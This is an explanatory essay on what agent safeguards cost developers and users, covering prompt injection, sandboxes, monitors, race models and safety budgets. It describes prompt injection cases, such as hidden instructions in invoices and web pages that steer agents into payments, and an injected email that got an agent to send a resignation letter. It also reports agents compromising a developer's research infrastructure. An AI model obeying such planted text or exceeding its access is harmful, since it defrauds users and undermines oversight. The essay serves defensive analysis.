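# How much capability and cost developers will give up for agent safety

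## What agent safeguards cost and how the cost is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, browsing websites or sending email. An agent that misreads a message may delete a file or send money to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Companies that build agents therefore add safeguards that limit what an agent can do or check what it does. These safeguards use computing power, slow the agent down, stop it from finishing some tasks, or require a person to approve its actions. The capability, money, time or freedom of action that someone gives up to use a safeguard is commonly called the safety tax.

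The term "safety tax" comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists it as another name for "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI aligned rather than leaving it unaligned. Following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, people who work on the problem either try to get companies to accept this cost, for instance by persuading them or helping them coordinate, or try to reduce it.

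### An agent that pays invoices

An agent might have access to a small company's mailbox and bank account. Each morning it reads the new email, finds the invoices, checks them against the company's orders and pays them. The agent runs on a language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. The model cannot make payments by itself. To pay an invoice, it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and the details, here the payee and the amount. Ordinary software around the model reads the tool call, makes the payment and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop repeats until all the invoices have been handled.

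Suppose one of the emails comes from a fraudster. The fraudster has added a message to AI assistants under the invoice, in white text on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and instructing them to pay the new account. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker.

Criminals already hide instructions for AI agents in emails and on websites. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The senders posed as a cybersecurity firm, sent financial controllers fake invoices for around $88,000, and hid instructions for email agents in white text one pixel high. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has also found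 hidden instructions in phishing emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found websites with concealed text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never be able to fully prevent language models from obeying such text. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a web form and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this completely by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database never treats a form entry as a command. David C points out that a language model has no separate channels for commands and data, and receives both the owner's request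 and the fraudster's sentence as tokens. Developers can train a model to give priority to real instructions, or mark outside text as data, but these measures make attacks harder without ruling them out. David C therefore puts more weight on ordinary software that limits what the agent can do, whatever text has reached the model.

Most of what developers give up for agent safety comes from limiting an agent's actions, because those limits also restrict its honest work. By contrast, separating commands from data in a database takes nothing away from a website's honest customers. David C relays a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Suppliers have no permission to spend the company's money, so an invoice agent that has just read a supplier's invoice would lose its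 permission to pay it. Under this rule, a simple agent would be safe from fraudulent invoices, but it would be useless to its owner because it couldn't pay legitimate ones either.

### Four safeguards and three parties who pay

A less drastic option is to run the agent in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach. The invoice agent could then open the mailbox and the payment service but nothing else on the company's computers. Another is to remove some of the agent's tools or limit what the rest accept. The payment tool might, for example, reject any payee not already in the company's books.

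A dual-model design splits the agent into a planning model that never sees untrusted text and a second model that reads it but cannot act. For example, the planner would decide to pay a supplier the amount due, and the reader would only fetch the amount from an email. A monitor is a separate model or program that checks an agent's inputs or actions and can warn or block. It might stop a payment to a bank account the supplier has never used before.

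Companies combine several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside model alignment.

Three parties can bear the cost of a safeguard. Model developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the models. Agent builders make or deploy an agent on top of a model, and users give the agent work. One company can have two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also builds ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent.

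OpenAI paid for the work and computing needed to protect its Atlas agent against prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to invent attacks, try each one on a simulation of the agent, study the result and revise the attack. One of the model's emails got the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then retrained the agent against such attacks.

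Safeguards also require effort from users. The agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email, and OpenAI wants users to check those requests carefully. OpenAI also advises them to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, and to give it narrow tasks rather than broad discretion over their email. This advice is sensible, but following it removes some of the convenience that made people want an agent.

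Each party can also refuse a safeguard or shift its burden to someone else. A developer can skip the extra training, a builder can leave out the monitor, and a user can switch on bypass mode, which lets an agent act without asking permission. A confirmation box costs the builder almost nothing to add because it relies on the user's attention, so it will look very cheap in the builder's accounts.

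### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as an alignment researcher at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new. He divided what developers give up for alignment into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version of itself. A development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a freshly trained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

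Leike's examples come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. Its scores fell on some tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data into the new training. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time and about three months later on, because the team could reuse its data and code.

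A performance tax can also be negative. On average, human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training that made the model better behaved also made it far more useful. So it isn't safe to assume that a safeguard reduces performance until someone has measured its effect.

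Leike designed the scheme for training models, but it also applies to agents if we compare each agent with the same agent without the safeguard. For the invoice agent, the performance tax is the invoices it no longer pays correctly. The development tax is the weeks engineers spend splitting it into two models, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay in launching it. A developer with a million customers can spread the engineering work over all of them, but the loss in correctly paid invoices recurs every day.

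OpenAI incurred something like a time-to-deployment tax in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service in which it trained models and then restored it with heavy restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives the length of the pause but not how much it delayed any release.

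### Converting lost performance into compute

A drop in test scores is hard to compare with a financial cost. Leike therefore measures the tax as the percentage of extra inference compute (the computing used to run a model rather than train it) that the safer model needs to regain its earlier performance. If it always needs the best of two attempts to do so, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100%.

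Leike's second example mistakenly gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs the best of four attempts on a tenth of its tasks. The model would have made one of those attempts anyway, so the tax is three extra attempts on a tenth of the tasks, or 30%.

Suppose the invoice agent pays 80 of 100 invoices correctly without a safeguard and 70 with one. If a second try at a failed invoice also works 70% of the time, about 14 second tries will bring the total back to 80. If every try costs the same, the tax is about 14%.

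That result depends on two assumptions that often don't hold for agents. First, someone has to be able to tell a good attempt from a bad one before it takes effect. This is easy enough with a draft or a piece of code, but a payment to the wrong account takes effect when the agent makes it. Second, the failures have to be partly a matter of luck. If the sandbox blocks the website where a supplier posts its invoices, every attempt to get them from that site will fail, however much compute the agent uses.

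### Five measures that do not add up

Since no conversion works everywhere, people who test safeguards report several measures.

| Measure | What it counts | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | The share of test tasks an agent finishes correctly | Invoices paid in full, to the right account |
| Tokens | The text that all the models involved read and write | A monitor that rereads every email adds to the bill |
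| Latency | The time a person or program waits for a result | Seconds per payment while a check runs |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless actions that a monitor wrongly blocks | Honest payments stopped as suspicious |
| Approval load | The number of times a person must approve something for the agent to finish its tasks | Clicks by the bookkeeper each morning |

Testers usually report a safeguard's extra tokens and time as overhead, a percentage of the tokens or time used without it. The dollar cost of that percentage depends on how much the agent was already used. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A monitor that added 10% would add $240 a day for that researcher. Leike similarly points out that a large percentage of a small base can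 still be small. If aligning a new model takes work worth 1% of its development cost, a 1,000% tax on that work brings it to only 11%.

The tasks an agent can no longer complete because of safeguards may matter more than the added token costs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to have the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the headcount. People who value agents that highly would probably accept a more expensive agent long before a much less capable one.

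The measures also affect one another. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, an agent needs 20 actions to clear the morning's invoices, and the errors are independent, the chance of a morning without a wrongful block is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Nearly one morning in five would then have at least one wrongful block. If the builder has chosen to end the job after a block, the completion rate falls. If the builder has chosen to send the bookkeeper a question instead, the completion rate doesn't change but the approval load rises. Two builders could therefore run the same monitor and publish very different figures for its cost.

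OpenAI's own figures from August 2026 show that a safeguard's apparent effect can depend heavily on what is measured. On August 7, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the allocation of AI chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. The safeguard therefore had a severe effect on Astra experiments but hardly changed total chip use. Neither measure shows how much research OpenAI lost, which is presumably what it would most like to know. A developer with a limited budget for safety could rank the same safeguards differently depending on which measure it used.

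### Converting lost performance into delay

Agents improve quickly, so a safeguard's tax can also be expressed as the time since agents without the safeguard were only as good as today's agent is with it.

OpenAI published figures that allow a rough calculation in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. That is one doubling in seven months. Suppose the growth was steady, meaning that success rose by the same factor every month, and suppose a safeguard costs the agent a tenth of its successes. In October it would then succeed on 41.4% of tasks instead of 46%. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings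 lost:

7 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 1.06 months

The safeguard would set the agent back about one month, to roughly where the unguarded agent stood in September. A safeguard that reduced successes by 30% would set it back 3.6 months, and one that halved them would set it back the full seven months.

This is an illustration, not a measurement of any real safeguard, and it assumes that the success rate grows by the same proportion each month. If the rate instead rose by the same number of percentage points each month, the 10% safeguard would set progress back 1.4 months. On tasks of four to eight hours, where EconoTimes reports a rise from 13% to 35%, proportional growth gives a delay of about three weeks. Such growth can't continue for long, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

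The figures are also less certain than the formula. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison and warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the rise could come from people learning what to delegate. If that accounted for half the growth on a logarithmic scale, model improvement alone would take 14 months to produce a doubling. The same safeguard would then cause a delay of about two months, because a given loss of performance takes longer to make up when progress is slower.

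## Four answers to how much developers will pay

AI safety researchers disagree about how large a safety tax companies will accept. Some expect companies to accept only a very small one, because rivals would overtake any company that accepted a larger one. Some think the tax can fall to zero, because a good safeguard also improves the product. Others would accept an enormous tax as long as it applied to very few actions. Still others doubt whether cost decides the matter at all.

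A simple rule helps to locate the disagreement. Someone who weighs only their own gains and losses will adopt a safeguard when

p·L·s + g > c

Here p is how much the safeguard lowers the probability of an accident on one task, L is the loss from an accident, and s is the share of that loss that falls on the decision-maker. The safeguard costs c and may also bring a gain, g, in sales or speed.

Suppose a monitor for the invoice agent costs $2 per task, brings in no extra sales, and lowers the probability of a $50,000 accident by 1 in 10,000 per task. It then prevents $5 of expected losses per task. A company that runs its own agent bears the whole loss (s = 1), so it will pay $2 to save $5. But if a builder sells the agent under a contract that leaves 80% of any loss with the customer (s = 0.2), the monitor saves the builder only $1 per task. The builder will refuse it, even though it would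 leave builder and customer together $3 better off per task. The builder would have to bear more than 40% of the loss to gain from the monitor.

Customers who understood the risk would pay up to $4 more per task for the guarded agent, and the builder could count that money as g. So the refusal depends on customers being unable to tell a guarded agent from an unguarded one. They often can't, because an agent with an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of completing 5,000 tasks without an accident.

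### Very little

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety group, describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. That limit is the developer's safety budget. One way to measure it is by lost speed. For example, a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing down all of the developer's staff and computers by 20% would. Within its budget, the developer chooses whatever reduces risk most relative to the usefulness lost.

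Suppose a developer will give up at most 10% of its speed for safety. A log-checking monitor reduces speed by 2% and a dual-model design reduces it by 15%, so the developer installs only the monitor. Safety-minded people can then look for a way to build the dual-model design with only an 8% reduction, so that both safeguards fit within the limit, or try to get the limit raised to 17%.

Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer. The first, a "rushed reasonable developer", has the beliefs about risk that a safety advocate would want, but can't stop, perhaps because a competitor a year behind would do more harm if it caught up. Progress in capabilities can make this developer willing to give up more for safety, since extra capability is worth less to a company that already has plenty. Shlegeris expects the effect to be weak in practice because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires,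 conversations and hacking.

Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risk, but people who do care have some influence over the developer. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit. In the simplest case, the company agrees to changes up to some total cost and lets the employees choose the ones that improve safety the most.

That budget could be tiny. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), also by Shlegeris, imagines a company where only ten employees take the risk from misaligned AI seriously. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. Their safeguards must also be very easy for others to comply with, because the company will roll back anything that makes another team's work harder. Shlegeris therefore favours techniques that keep the complexity within the safety team.

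Some readers found even this too hopeful. Ten people among 1,000 researchers would have a proportional share of 1% of the computing power. One commenter had argued for 3%, because some of the ten people's projects would look useful to the rest of the company too. Another thought 0.3% more likely, because the company would value safety work less than its other research. The same person said that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone's workflow alone, with the probable exception of monitoring the company's own agents after they have acted, which would disturb people only a little.

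Shlegeris offers the ten-person company as a plausible case to plan for, not a forecast of what every developer will do. In the later essay on the tradeoff model, Shlegeris is less keen on relying on a few insiders with techniques that require little sacrifice, and more interested in pressing companies to make larger sacrifices.

### The race model

Competition could lead developers to choose less safety than any of them wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

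A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, and that all n teams start with the same safety level. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth e times the safety level, because it matters who wins only if the AI works. Against that, the team adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at a safety level of μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is

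1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

When μ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. Two teams with enmity of e = 1 then face a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams face 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk disappears for two teams but is still 60% for five. Dropping precautions also harms the teams themselves, since two teams with e = 1 can each expect a payoff of 0.25, half of what each would get if both took every precaution.

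In this model, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if the same two teams know their own skill, whether or not they also know each other's. When everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts corners on safety if the runner-up is close behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, qualifies this finding because states that learn about their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart and then compete less.

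The model is simple, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, that teams know exactly how much a precaution improves safety, and that they reach equilibrium immediately, without a chance to respond to one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all firms equally. This may be reasonable for a global catastrophe, but when an agent pays a fraudster, it hurts one customer and perhaps the reputation of one developer. Rivals might even gain from it. So the formula shouldn't be applied directly to everyday agents.

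The result can change when firms respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the current state of the race. When the danger is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When it is intermediate, either racing or mutual restraint can last, and when it is high, only restraint can. So in the model, purely selfish firms will sometimes accept long delays. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

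The reason a developer refuses to slow down also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule limiting research at all three labs would stretch this to 69 months. Each lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds, which corresponds to s = 1/3 in the adoption rule. But a lab that slows down also loses some of its chance at the commercial prize, which is part of c.

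Gan estimates how much each of these forces matters. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, it explains 44%. These figures are averages, because the share depends on which of the two forces one removes first. They also apply to a scenario, not to real companies, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. Still, they give a reason to doubt that legal liability alone would fix the problem, because a developer could pay for all the harm from its accidents and still skip a safeguard that might lose it the market.

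People in a laboratory race also seem to respond more to their opponents than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference, even though each player bore the whole risk.

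Further analysis of the 338 participants found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Being behind seemed to have a similar effect, but the evidence is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the participants weren't running companies, so I would treat the results as hints.

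If developers will give up very little for safety, safeguards that noticeably slow agents down should disappear soon after a rival releases an agent without them. The remaining safeguards should be cheap and almost unnoticeable, and users should switch off any that annoy them. If a developer kept a burdensome safeguard for a year or more while a close rival went without it, and neither the law nor customers demanded it, that would be strong evidence against this answer. OpenAI's two-week training pause in July 2026 doesn't quite qualify, because the company's own research systems were at stake.

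### The tax can fall to zero or below

The training behind InstructGPT was worth more to its developer than it cost, and other companies copied the method without being persuaded because customers liked it. People who hope for a negative alignment tax want more techniques of this kind. They think commercial pressure towards more capable AI is too strong to stop, so the best safeguard is one that a company must adopt to stay competitive. For such a technique, g is larger than c in the adoption rule, so even a developer that bears none of the losses (s = 0) will adopt it.

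Agent safeguards could work this way too. A good sandbox might let the bookkeeper leave the invoice agent running overnight. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggests safety measures that improve the main product by catching failures such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules.

But a negative tax can depend on comparing the safer model with a weak one. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, while the people rating InstructGPT rewarded it for following instructions as well as for avoiding harm. A competitor could train a model just as hard to be helpful and skip the training to avoid harm. Suppose a raw model pays 40 of 100 invoices correctly, a model trained only to be helpful pays 85, and one trained to be both helpful and careful pays 80. The careful model pays 40 more invoices correctly than the raw model, but five fewer than the model a competitor would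 sell.

Engineers' time raises a similar problem. A safety project that brings in $1.2 million of sales for $1 million of work has paid for itself. But if the same engineers could have brought in $2 million on other work, the developer has still given up $800,000.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to work out when safety and capability conflict inside a model. The theory treats each as a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If α is the angle between the safety direction and the direction for some capability, the tax rate on that capability is

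τ = cos²α

At a right angle, τ is zero and training can make the model safer without affecting the capability. Otherwise, a training change that leaves the capability unaffected can achieve at most a fraction √(1 − τ) of the greatest safety gain possible for a change of that size. With τ = 0.19, for instance, that fraction is 90%.

Because the tax rate τ uses the squared cosine, it equals 1 whether the two directions are opposite or the same. Every gain in safety reduces capability in the first case and increases it in the second, so distinguishing the worst possible tax from the best possible subsidy also requires the sign of the cosine. Young does derive a negative tax for the case where the capability changes a developer wants also point towards safety.

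Young also predicts that part of the tax will shrink as models grow. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so even the directions for unrelated concepts overlap a little. If the unrelated capabilities point in random directions, this part of the tax is roughly their number divided by the number of dimensions. For 100 capabilities and 4,000 dimensions it is 2.5%, and doubling the dimensions halves it. The rest comes from real connections between safety and capability in the data, and a bigger model won't remove it. Researchers could test this by measuring the tax on each kind of task in models of increasing size. The theory covers only changes to the model itself, so it doesn't apply to a sandbox, where the tax depends on things like which websites it blocks.

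The main objection is that developers sacrifice nothing by adopting a technique that pays for itself, so its success doesn't show what they would do about a safeguard that loses money. I think this is right, but safeguards with a negative tax still matter because each one leaves more of the safety budget for the others. If they are common, companies will probably adopt them quickly and keep them when nobody is checking. The hope for a negative tax would look much weaker if the safeguards that prevented the worst accidents were also the ones that customers paid to avoid.

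### A large tax on a few dangerous actions

Most tasks that people give to agents can't cause a catastrophe. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (2026), Ozzie Gooen argues that companies could reserve slow, expensive and very reliable agents for the less than 1% of tasks that can. The usual objection that a slow or expensive safeguard can't compete in the market assumes that the agent must apply it to every task.

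If all actions normally cost about the same, and a fraction f of them instead costs m times as much, the total cost rises by f × (m − 1). Making 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much therefore adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. But a selector has to pick out the dangerous actions, and the added cost depends heavily on how accurately it does so. If it flags 5% of actions, the added cost is 495%, which makes the total cost nearly six times the original.

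To keep the added cost below 20%, the selector can flag only about 0.2% of actions. If 0.1% are truly dangerous and it flags them all, it can also flag roughly one harmless action in 1,000 by mistake. Dangerous tasks may also use more computing than average. If they use ten times as much, they already account for 1% of the total cost, and making them 100 times as expensive will nearly double that total.

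Even so, concentrating the cost can change a builder's decision. If an ordinary task costs two cents, the 100-fold treatment adds about $2 per task, or almost $2,000 for 1,000 tasks. The earlier builder, which bears a fifth of any loss, would save only $1,000 in expected losses. If all of the danger lies in one of those tasks and the builder can identify it, treating only that task saves the same $1,000 for about $2.

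Flagging 50 tasks would cost about $100, which is still a bargain. So an overhead of 495% may be acceptable if accidents are expensive enough. But it turns a $20 bill into one of about $119, and customers will certainly notice the higher price even if they can't see any difference in risk.

Gooen suggests two ways to find or create a small set of critical tasks. The more obvious is to get better at recognising them. For example, migrating a large company's database is riskier than migrating a local one. Companies can also redesign work so that the dangerous part is small. They already do this with bank accounts by letting a few trusted employees use them directly and requiring everyone else to submit a request. Similarly, a cheap invoice agent could read email and match orders, and hand over to a much more careful agent only when a payment would go to a new account.

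This approach fails if the danger is widely spread. Gooen concedes that this is possible but thinks it unlikely, given a reasonable effort to contain the critical work. I am less sure about prompt injection, since an attacker benefits from making a dangerous action look routine. If the selector catches only 80% of the danger, the expensive agent can remove at most 80% of it, however reliable it is.

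Gooen expects that if someone offered a much more robust agent today at 100 times the price, people would use it for some of their most important work. A healthy market for such agents would support the idea. Repeated serious accidents would count heavily against it if they began with actions that no sensible selector would have flagged.

### Cost is not what decides

Shlegeris also explains that the safety-budget model works when the people pushing for safety choose the safeguards themselves and know what they are doing. But the pressure often comes from regulators, poorly informed staff or the public. A company will then adopt whatever satisfies those people at the lowest cost, which may not be what makes its AI safest.

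Redwood Research's essay describes several ways this can happen. If employees are angry about safety but haven't thought much about it, the company has most reason to choose measures that calm them. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their own audience. Lawmakers must pick safeguards in advance, preferably ones an outsider can verify, and company lobbyists may then get the law changed. In all of these situations, a measure benefits from being easy to explain and check.

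A small change to the invoice example shows how a worse safeguard can be chosen over a better one. Suppose the builder that bears a fifth of the losses could either retrain its agent for $1.50 per task, which lowers the probability of an accident by 1 in 10,000, or have a person sign off on payments for $2 per task, which lowers it by half as much. The retraining is worth $1 per task to the builder and the sign-off 50 cents, so it would refuse both.

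But an auditor can count signatures much more easily than judge a retrained model. If a failed audit would cost the builder an average of $3 per task, the sign-off becomes worth $3.50, and the builder adopts it. The builder still leaves out the retraining, even though it is cheaper and prevents twice as many accidents. The adoption rule can cover this case if g includes the avoided penalty, but then g may have very little to do with safety.

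In theory, a regulator could avoid the problem by capping the total risk and letting each company find the cheapest way to meet the cap. Shlegeris thinks this is unlikely to work for the risk of an AI takeover. He expects companies to impose risks of around 10% or 20% a year, which would seem insane to a regulator who believed the figure. So if a company passes an official test that requires a much lower risk, Shlegeris thinks the test is probably inaccurate.

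The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, making every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while limiting research at every lab lowers it to 4.1%. The companies may have accepted audits because audits are easy to verify and explain, but a limit on speed would also cost them far more, so the accord fits the low-budget view just as well.

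Comparing safeguards that cost about the same would be more informative. If checkability matters more than cost, we would expect companies to adopt the safeguards they can show to an auditor and neglect those that nobody outside the company can verify. If cost predicts adoption equally well no matter who applies the pressure, Shlegeris's simpler model is good enough.

### What remains in dispute

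Much of this disagreement depends on how large the costs are. Even ten worried employees might be able to put in place a monitor that adds 1% to the computing bill. One that adds 300% would need either a very good selector or a very determined customer. Measurements on working agents can settle some of the disagreement, including whether a safeguard adds enough usefulness to cover its cost.

It is harder to say which developers will give up capability or money for safety when their rivals may not. The race models predict opposite outcomes depending on how dangerous the technology is and whether firms can see and respond to each other, so we have to rely more on how companies and users actually behave.

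Computer security has a much longer record of people accepting or refusing protections with drawbacks, including a rule of thumb that defences with more than about 10% overhead aren't widely adopted. People also disagree about whether that record is a good guide to AI agents. A memory protection slows a program down but usually lets it finish, whereas a safeguard on an agent may prevent it from doing the job.

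## The cost of sandboxes and restricted tools

A sandbox can slow an agent down or cut it off from something it needs. Most benchmarks of sandboxes measure the delay, which is small on a well-prepared system. Lost access is harder to measure. Evidence of it comes from bug reports about servers that an agent can't reach, and from tests where agents with restricted tools leave most of their tasks unfinished.

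### How a sandbox confines an agent

To open a file or send data, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, memory and network. All sandboxes limit what system calls can do.

The lightest kind of sandbox relies on the computer's kernel. Suppose the invoice agent is about to run a program that extracts text from a PDF. The software around the agent first gives the kernel rules, for instance that the program may read the invoice folder, write to one temporary folder and make no network connections. The kernel then checks each system call and returns an error if the rules don't allow it. The program can't get around this by starting another program because child processes inherit the restrictions, as alejandromp4 explains in *Build an Agent Harness*.

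Macs have a built-in system of this kind called Seatbelt. On Linux, Landlock restricts access to files and network ports, while seccomp blocks chosen types of system call. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, uses all three. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that the agent can write only to folders the user has approved and has no outgoing network connection by default.

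Many jobs need some network access, though. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends its traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections only to approved websites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs limits on both files and the network. A hijacked agent could send secret files to an attacker if it had no network limits, and it could escape the sandbox and reach the network if it had no file limits.

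An agent in one of these sandboxes still uses the same kernel as everything else on the computer, so a bug in that kernel could let it escape. Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the agent and the real one. The substitute runs as an ordinary program and handles the agent's system calls. The extra step takes time, and build tools that depend on fine details of the real kernel may not work.

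A microVM goes further and gives the agent a small virtual computer with its own stripped-down kernel. A hijacked agent would then have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host, the computer that runs it. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a microVM with no network card. Every connection passes through a program on the host, which checks the destination and adds any password or key, so the agent never holds them. An invoice agent could log in to the payment service this way without knowing the company's password. The agent's edits to files come back as a list of changes, which the host checks file by file.

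### What each kind adds in time

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give approximate startup times for several kinds of sandbox. Sandlock is their own, and combines Landlock and seccomp.

| Sandbox | What separates the agent from the computer | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Rules in the computer's own kernel | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap or Firejail | A restricted view of the computer, with the same kernel | 30 ms |
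| Firecracker microVM | A virtual machine with its own kernel | 100 ms |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a program | 200 ms |
| Docker container without administrator rights | A packaged set of files, with the same kernel | 300 ms |

These differences matter if the agent starts a new sandbox for every command. At 30 commands a minute, it would spend nine seconds of each minute starting Docker containers but only about 0.2 seconds starting Sandlock. An agent that keeps one container open for the whole job avoids most of that delay.

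Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a six-core Linux machine, where it added about 5 ms to a trivial command. They also sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients to Redis, an in-memory database. Redis handled 75,200 writes a second with Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Under Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed.

Rules that name particular websites are slower because a supervising program has to handle each message. With such rules, a very short network exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. This delay is negligible for an agent, since a call to a language model takes 0.1 to 10 seconds. But running Redis, a database, isn't much like an agent's usual work. Building software, for example, can require opening thousands of small files. Wang and Zheng checked that common build tools ran but didn't time them.

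Preparing the sandbox can take much longer than starting it. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container whose files weren't yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack software packages. Ghosh's test of Tracekit Box took 28.5 seconds, including the download, the boot and 13 checks, although Firecracker itself boots in a few hundred milliseconds.

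Readie, which runs on gVisor, prepares sandboxes faster by storing snapshots of their memory with common packages already loaded. Restoring a snapshot takes 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 100-megabyte snapshot is ready in about 0.63 seconds. The system picks the snapshot that will get the code running soonest, then loads any missing packages.

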